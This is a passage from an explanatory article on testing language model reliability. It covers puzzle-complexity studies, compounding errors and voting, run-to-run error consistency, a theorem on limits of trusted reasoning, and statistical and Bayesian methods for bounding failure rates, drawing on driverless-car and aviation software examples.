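*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended this kind of test to nine puzzles. Each has a finite number of possible states and explicit rules for what is valid, so a program can check an answer without a human judge. The set includes three of Apple's puzzles, but not Blocks World, and adds Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph coloring, letter arithmetic, the water jug puzzle and Boolean satisfiability. In Boolean satisfiability, or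 SAT, the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds.

The six models were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested. The researchers sorted the problems into five or six levels of difficulty and defined the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply.

| Puzzle | Highest level that all six models solved | Models that did best |
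|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, at least level 4 |
| Water jug | 3 | Gemini 3 Pro, level 4 |
| SAT | 2 | GPT-5 Pro, level 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | 3 | DeepSeek V3.2, level 6 |
| Sudoku | None | GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2, level 1 |

GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, yet it failed at a level of the Tower of Hanoi that DeepSeek V3.2 passed. A failure threshold therefore applies to one model on one kind of puzzle and doesn't predict how the same model will do on another.

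Averaged over all the puzzles, the steepest fall came between levels 3 and 4. Utsho and colleagues argue that a system that follows an algorithm would decline gradually, whereas a sudden drop suggests pattern matching. This inference is weak because the levels are not equal steps, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer scale might reveal a more gradual decline. In the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even a small, constant error rate per move would produce a steep drop.

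The failure criterion also matters here. An answer in the wrong format counted as a failure even if the reasoning behind it was sound. As the researchers describe it, the checking program for Checker Jumping could also have passed an illegal solution, because it accepted a jump over any checker, while the rules allow jumps only over checkers of the other color.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably lead to more correct answers. From level 3 to level 5, some long chains of reasoning ended in invalid solutions, and others became repetitive or broke off. But harder problems tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so this pattern doesn't show what more reasoning would do on a given problem. To find out, testers have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same problem.

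*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compares models with and without a reasoning mode. The task is to join up chains of equivalences, such as A = B and B = C, in increasingly large problems. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini had error rates of only about 1% at size 144. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.2 became unreliable as soon as an answer took more than one step.

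### Newer models, with and without tools

Apple's thresholds come from models of early 2025 and are now out of date. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) ran a comparable test on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They replaced the puzzle with a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term is 1 when three particular inputs out of twelve are all 1, and a switch turns it on or off. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of the active terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

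The model sees some of the terms and has to use 32 examples to find the next one. It works out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancels that, and looks for the three inputs that explain what remains. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

The difficulty setting, called depth, is the number of known terms. On average, half are active in any example. The model therefore has to evaluate about 240 terms at depth 15 and about 4,100 at depth 255. It doesn't need more examples as depth increases, so nearly all the added difficulty is routine calculation.

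| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol without tools | Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | GPT-5.6 Sol running code | Claude Opus 4.8 running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Even counting these as failures, it scored 88%, compared with 1% without tools. Both models ran at high reasoning effort, so long reasoning alone didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers tested no depths between 15 and 127, so the results don't show where in that range the models begin to fail. The results also can't be converted into a number of Tower of Hanoi disks.

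Koplow and colleagues also tested whether two small Qwen models could carry out a program they had written. They let the models solve one step at depth 31 with code, then left the successful program and its output in view, turned off code execution and asked for the next step. Neither model got more than 0.4% right, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. Apple had similarly found that models given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi couldn't carry it out reliably.

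A collapse on long calculations doesn't measure a model's reasoning in general. Koplow and colleagues take reported solutions to previously unsolved problems as a sign that models can, to some extent, reason beyond their training data. Their example is OpenAI's September 2026 manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem. Work on such problems depends mainly on finding the right ideas, which a test that keeps adding routine steps hardly measures.

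## How can a chance slip be told apart from a limit of the system?

A system that gets nearly every step right can still fail almost every time on a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. That chance falls to one half at about 69 steps with 99% accuracy per step, and at about 693 steps with 99.9%.

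The table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi, where a constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would almost certainly score zero in 25 attempts at ten disks, and so would a model with no method for solving the puzzle. The two would look the same on a graph of accuracy on whole puzzles, like those in Apple's study.

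Real errors are seldom independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work out value-added tax, points out that a chain of steps does better than the formula predicts when its errors fall on the same hard cases. If each of ten steps fails in 1% of cases, about 90% of cases come out fully correct when the errors are independent, and 99% do when all ten steps fail on the same cases. Handing work from one agent to another can also introduce new errors, which makes the chain do worse than the formula predicts.

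### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how models depart from the formula on a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. That chance would have been 86% if accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, so the models' accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

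Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the history to include a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the small models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But the models, including the largest, did worse as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

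Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without reasoning, hiding the older turns helped. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the checks used up space and contained mistakes of their own.

The researchers also asked models to add many numbers in a single turn, and measured the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These 2025 models are no longer current, but their results show how much small error rates matter. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one per 10,000 steps.

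Self-conditioning also seems to happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents and judged that it could explain roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

### Running the same input again

If a model gets the same input right on some runs and wrong on others, chance plays at least some part. A run of failures is harder to interpret. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that models fail to produce but may still recognize, calculates how many attempts testers need. An answer that a model gives 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in 10 samples, and a 12% chance of not appearing in 20. Twenty failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%,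 at 95% confidence, and testers would need about 300 to bring that upper limit below 1%. When the researchers doubled their original number of attempts, the right word turned up for 11.2% of the English words they had classed as failures.

Voting provides a second check. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of three answers is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is at most

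3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

If a model always fails on the same 1% of inputs, a majority vote over its repeated answers is still wrong 1% of the time. Testers can therefore compare the error rate before and after a vote. A large drop points to chance slips, and no change points to consistent failures. Most systems have both kinds of error. In arithmetic tests by Kim and colleagues, for example, the errors that remained after a vote were concentrated on a few numbers.

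With only two runs per question, testers can calculate a risk ratio, as *MortarBench* (2026) does for AI agents that process mortgage applications. The researchers made two sets of documents for each question and compared the results:

risk ratio = P(second wrong, given first wrong) / P(second wrong, given first right)

A ratio of 1 means the errors are independent. The ratios ranged from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model, and the researchers concluded that most errors came from consistent false beliefs.

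This conclusion is too strong, because a high ratio can also arise when the model is more likely to fail on some questions than on others. Suppose a model fails half the time on 10% of the questions and 2% of the time on the rest. After an error, the chance of failing the same question again is about 37%, compared with about 4.6% after a correct answer. The ratio is about 8, although the model doesn't fail consistently on any question. Testers need many runs of each question to tell this case from one where the model fails certain questions every time.

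A vote can also pick a wrong answer when the model is capable of the right one. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examined tasks where a model had to plan a workflow and a wrong plan won the vote. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again on 24 of 25 such tasks in a separate run, and on 14 of 15 when testers generated the plans in a different way. With GPT-4o-mini, the same wrong plan won on only 5 of 22 tasks when the method changed. An error that disappears when testers change the method is unlikely to be a limit of the model.

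Polling different models doesn't make their errors independent either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may also have lowered the majority's score, but independent errors would have been much more scattered across the wrong options.

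### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, and made every move correctly.

The researchers divided the task into single moves. Each call to the model included only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model gave the next move and the resulting position, which software passed to the next call. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that these often came from confused reasoning.

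If all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that the right answer wins with a required lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where p is the chance that a single vote is right. The researchers report error rates on the order of one in 1,000 for shorter answers. At exactly that rate, a single vote per move would practically never complete the puzzle. A required lead of two votes would complete it about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

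The researchers had supplied much of the solution in advance. Under their strategy, if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. This works for any even number of disks and leaves nothing to plan. Meyerson and colleagues report that models often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, but the run tested only whether the model could carry it out. The run shows that failures on long versions of this puzzle need not mean that a model can't apply the rule. It doesn't show that voting alone made the difference, since each call also started from a short, clean record. When Sinha and colleagues tried voting on every turn of their addition task, with the model's earlier answers still in view, it helped only slightly.

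Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one on every move. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran 10,000 random moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, although discarding badly formatted answers made this rarer. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in the sample of wrong answers that the researchers published, the model had read one list from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where disk 2 was on top, so it moved disk 13 there. The correct move eventually won, but if the model had misread the list slightly more often than it read it correctly, more votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

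This apparently happens in Checker Jumping. *LEAD* reports that voting on single moves works for the Tower of Hanoi, where the error rate is low throughout, but not for Checker Jumping, where errors cluster on a few hard moves. Looking several moves ahead before choosing helped with those hard moves.

### Are failures less consistent when reasoning is longer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error changes from run to run. They divide the error on a task into two parts:

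error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, a programming task might have one automatic check, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes 90% of the time, its average is 0.9, so bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total error is 0.10, and variance makes up 90% of it. If the model never passes, its results don't vary, so the share is zero.

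The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

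*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that that comparison may instead be explained by how the questions are built, because a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern is weak evidence about the models. Testers can still use the correlation to choose which failed attempts to rerun, favoring those with unusually long reasoning.

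*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning turned on and off, and found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This seems to contradict the result from Hägele and colleagues, but they mainly compared attempts of different lengths within one setting. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Claude Sonnet 4. More reasoning can therefore make a model's errors rarer and more alike overall, while its longest attempts remain its least consistent.

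Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. With o4-mini on science questions, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't average several attempts, because it can't go back and try again.

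Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure is weak evidence for this because it gives the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of consistent error that remains. Variance can make up a large share of a model's error even if the model fails every time on a few dangerous inputs. In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong forum post, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

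### Limits that follow from a proof

Repeated tests can make a limit more and more likely, but a mathematical proof can establish one without any tests. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
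- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The simplest version assumes that the AI system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. A program G runs A on the question of whether G will stop. G then runs forever if A answers yes, and stops immediately if A gives any other answer.

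An accurate A can't answer "yes", because that answer would be false, so G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. The full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random, and shows that their chance of giving the right answer is exactly zero. Retraining could produce a new system that solves G, but that system would fail on a new program built around it.

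The argument depends heavily on trusting that A is accurate. Without that trust, it proves only that G stops if A is accurate, and A could state that conditional too without contradicting itself. The person gets further than A only by assuming A's accuracy, and under the definition of human-level reasoning, a solution based on that assumption counts as provably correct. Panigrahy and Sharan allow the trust to come from theory, tests or both. If it comes from tests, the assumption could be wrong.

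The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines in general. If a program consulted a particular person and then did the opposite of what that person predicted, the person would be stuck in the same way, though an onlooker might not be. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they distinguish their result from the older argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that people can see truths no machine can prove. Critics of that argument reply that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

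The theorem also can't explain why a language model fails at arithmetic or puzzles, because it assumes a system that never makes false claims, and language models sometimes do. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related result for a weaker requirement, that a system's stated probabilities be within 25 percentage points of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains.

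### Worst cases and ordinary problems

A worst-case result shows that at least one input is hard, or that no method is fast on every input, but not how common the hard inputs are. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, more speculatively, that programs that refer to an AI system may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. Similarly, Turing showed that no program can decide in every case whether another program stops, but the answer is obvious for a program that prints one word and ends.

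The same caution applies to NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest plan in Blocks World. Small cases can be easy, and so can large ones with a helpful structure. An approximate answer may also be much easier to find than the best one. If a model fails on a logic formula with ten variables, NP-hardness doesn't explain the failure, because an ordinary computer can try all 1,024 combinations almost instantly. Worst cases matter more when an attacker chooses the inputs or a developer promises correct answers on every input.

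Worst cases still exist when the size of the problem is limited. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of linked points. For an accurate and trusted system that always gives the same answer to the same question, they construct a network of any chosen size T in which no route exists. The system needs almost T steps to determine this, although a person who trusts the system has a short proof of it. But this network, too, is designed to be hard for that particular system, so the result doesn't show how long the system would need for an ordinary road map.

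Theory can also show that a type of system can do a task it fails at in practice. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and in principle such a network can add up a list of numbers at once. Yet when Sinha and colleagues had models answer without any written reasoning, even the largest couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. The failure was a limit of those models as trained, not of every model with that design.

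### A procedure for diagnosing a failure

1. Check the test. Confirm that the problem has a solution, that the grader is right and that a full answer fits within the output limit.
2. Run the same input at least 20 times and keep every answer. Mixed results point to chance, while the same wrong answer each time points to a consistent error.
3. Change the wording, names or answer format without changing the difficulty. If the failure disappears, it depends on the form of the input and isn't a logical limit.
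4. If the task is long, test single steps from correct starting points and multiply their success rates. If the whole task does much worse than this product, correct the earlier mistakes in the record and see whether accuracy recovers.
5. Take a vote on each step. If the system now completes the task, chance slips were probably the main cause. If the vote keeps failing at the same step, study that step by itself.
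6. Raise and lower the difficulty with everything else fixed. Call the failure a logical limit only if the system succeeds on easier versions and fails consistently from some level upward, under several wordings.
7. Attribute the failure to a theorem only if both the system and the problem meet its assumptions.

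## When has a test covered enough of the relevant inputs?

A system that passes every test can still fail in use, but the number of tests limits how often. Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from the reference distribution and see no failures. If the failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

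(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 tests, that limit is about 3 in 1,000. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the system fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 474,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

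The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the testers reach 300,000 tests by running 3,000 prompts 100 times each. If the model either always fails on a prompt or never does, the repeats add no information, and the results support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 1,000.

### Clean records and very high reliability

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

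That calculation assumes a perfect record. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Rates of less serious events can be measured with much less driving because the events are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match them. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then, a small fraction of what driverless fleets have driven since.

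Aviation's strictest target is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a given critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Testers can't confirm a very low failure rate by waiting for failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for a single failure.

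Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the progress of bug fixing. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

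Redundancy has a similar problem. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, a majority vote will go wrong only about three times in a trillion runs. But testers can't confirm independence at that level without measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment with less reliable software, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

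Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working after t hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. A developer's good record adds less confidence than one might expect. If ten earlier products all met their target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12, or 92%, chance of meeting its own.

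Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system and on the evidence testers can collect about it. They therefore reject the numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. Butler and Finelli describe an exception to their own conclusion, a system that receives only one input a day in use. If testers can run ten inputs a second, they can test such a system against the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years.

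Language models are closer to this exception than to flight controls, because developers can run many copies at once. A few million tests of short answers are affordable, so it is feasible to test for a failure limit of one in a million. As Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, cheaper computing makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test setup and the failure criterion are correct.

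### Adding other evidence

The 95% in the rule of three means that a system with a failure probability above the limit would pass that many tests in a row less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. To calculate that, testers have to say how likely they thought this was before the test, and Bayesian inference then updates this prior belief with the results.

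A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, testers state only the parts of the prior they can defend, then calculate the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those parts would allow.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example. Suppose a company has confidence θ, before any road tests, that its car meets a target death rate ε, which is 100 times lower than the human rate p. In the worst case, all of this confidence sits exactly at ε, and all the remaining doubt sits just above p, since a clean record can barely distinguish a car slightly worse than people from one slightly better. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as people is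 then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the required mileage.

| Confidence before the road test (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The distance in the 50% row is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If the company starts with 90% confidence, it needs only a quarter of that distance, but it has assumed most of the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car. A language model that answers questions directly seldom has such a part, so its developer would find 90% confidence hard to defend. The method also can't support a claim stronger than the original target, however far the car drives.

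A prior that looks neutral can greatly affect how many tests are required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many inputs a program must handle correctly before there is a 99% chance that it will also handle the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it must handle 4,602.

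Salako and Muhammad then kept only three facts from the uniform prior: how much probability it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with these facts, the system must handle 46,861 inputs without a failure. The uniform prior's shape within the three ranges had therefore reduced the number of tests required by about 42,000, though nobody had evidence for that shape. They accept that demonstrating very high reliability often remains infeasible, because a conservative calculation can do so only with strong prior beliefs.

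### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

If the inputs come from real use, a test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the total probability of failure, including kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. But most tests of AI systems find failures. Developers fix the kinds they have seen and want to know how likely they are to encounter a new kind.

Suppose 1,000 tests reveal various kinds of failure, 12 of which occur exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing's idea, the chance that the next test will show a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. To see why, imagine shuffling the 1,000 tests. The last one shows a kind of failure absent from the other 999 only if it is one of the 12 tests that revealed a kind seen just once, and the chance of that is 12 in 1,000. If the estimate is right, the next 100 tests have about a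 70% chance of revealing at least one new kind.

The estimate assumes that every test is drawn independently from the same distribution. A search that targets inputs near the boundary of failure violates this assumption by design. Replaying real users' conversations comes closer to meeting it, but only for the period when those conversations took place.

Testers also have to sort failures into kinds consistently. If they merged the 12 unique failures into four broader kinds, each seen three times, the estimate would fall to zero even though the system hadn't changed. They should settle the categories before they look at the results. Even with sensible categories, some kinds of failure may remain unseen when the estimate is zero, because 1,000 tests can easily miss a kind that occurs once in 1,000 uses.

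The number of undiscovered kinds of failure is a poor guide to risk. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem because it measures the total probability of the unseen kinds rather than their number. But it doesn't account for severity, so testers may want a separate estimate for severe failures.

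*STADS*, a 2018 paper by Böhme, applied this reasoning to software by treating testing as a search for new species. Its main application is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each path that an input takes through the program's code counts as a species. If a tool has tried a billion inputs and seen 50 paths exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 20 million chance of following a new path. The first input to cause a crash would also count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes the first crash is at most this high.

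Most modern fuzzing tools keep the inputs that reached new code and make variations on them, so the distribution of inputs keeps changing. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the ordinary estimates of residual risk are then far too low. An engineer who used them to decide when to stop might need a campaign many times longer to reach the intended level of risk. Searches for failures in AI systems often adapt in the same way, so testers should not apply the simple formula to their results.

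### Coverage of the network and of its inputs

Programmers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests execute. This doesn't help with a neural network, which runs practically the same code whatever its input. Pei, Cao and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of a network's neurons (its basic units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. This measure at least distinguishes between tests, since a handful of inputs could execute all of a network's code while activating only a minority of its neurons.

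Later experiments cast doubt on whether higher neuron coverage makes a better test. Zenan Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that earlier successes probably came from the search for inputs designed to fool the network, which researchers had used to raise coverage. Such a search finds errors whether or not it activates new neurons.

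Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term to standard attack methods that rewarded activating more neurons. Among the resulting tests, those with higher coverage found fewer defects, used inputs that were less natural and pushed the network toward a narrower range of answers. The experiments used image networks that are small by current standards, so they don't rule out a better internal measure for language models. But they do show that testers can't assume activating more neurons means finding more failures.

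A likely reason is that a network's behavior depends on combinations of neurons. One picture of a cat and one of a truck might together activate every neuron in a small network, but the testers would have learned only how it handles those two pictures.

Other measures are based on the inputs. In combinatorial testing, engineers list the conditions that might matter, such as weather, light and road type, and the values each can take. Ten conditions with four values each give about a million combinations (4¹⁰). But there are only 720 pairs of values from different conditions, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. Covering every set of three values takes more tests, but still far fewer than a million.

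The evidence for this approach comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) examined failure reports from several kinds of systems and found that most failures depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. AI systems may not follow this pattern. A list of broad conditions such as "contains a fraction" would have missed gpt-oss-20b's trouble with 2/7. Testing every listed combination also doesn't measure how likely the system is to fail in use, because the test includes rare and common combinations equally often.

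Developers of driverless cars often use catalogues of scenarios, such as a merge or a pedestrian stepping into the road. Li and colleagues divide each scenario into a fixed part, which includes the road layout, and a moving part, which includes the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. A catalogue has to cover both parts. It can list road types fairly completely, but speeds and distances vary continuously, so testers can run only a sample of them.

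That sample is more informative if the driving program behaves consistently. When a car completes a merge, testers would like to assume that it could also complete the merge starting from any point along the way. Li and colleagues call this determinacy, and argue that coverage measures assume it. Most of the programs they tested behave inconsistently, so marking a scenario as passed may mean only that the car passed one run, and it could still fail if it started from a position it had already driven through.

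### Unlisted inputs and later changes

Random sampling and coverage measures miss different situations. A random sample of real use can include situations nobody thought to list, but it will almost certainly leave out one that occurs once in a billion miles. A coverage measure based on a catalogue can include that situation, but only if somebody listed it. Testers who use both methods can still miss a failure that is both rare and unforeseen.

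Conventional software leaves fewer surprises of this kind. In Lohn's example of automatic brakes without AI, designers decide in advance how the brakes will respond to each combination of speed and radar signal, and reviewers can check those decisions in the code. An AI system makes such decisions during use, after testing has ended. Lohn considers testing straightforward in principle, though possibly expensive, when engineers understand the full range of inputs, but with AI systems they often don't.

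The system and its use also change after the test. According to Zhao, an assessment of a language model depends on the hidden instructions that the operator adds to each conversation, the documents the model can retrieve and the filters on its output, as well as the model's trained weights. A change to any of these, or to what people ask, can make old results less relevant.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles such a change might require. Suppose a company starts out 90% confident that its car meets a strict safety target, drives the required 69 million miles without a death, and then updates the software. If the company is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the old miles count in full, so it needs no more. If it is 99% sure, it has to drive the new version about 19 million miles without a death to make the same claim. If it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million,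 more than the original version did, because it started out 90% sure that the original met the target but is only 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to another city.

### Errors in the failure criterion

None of these methods helps if the testers mark the answers wrongly. Chandra and colleagues had this problem with *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49. The testers had first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model was right and had found errors in the human solutions.

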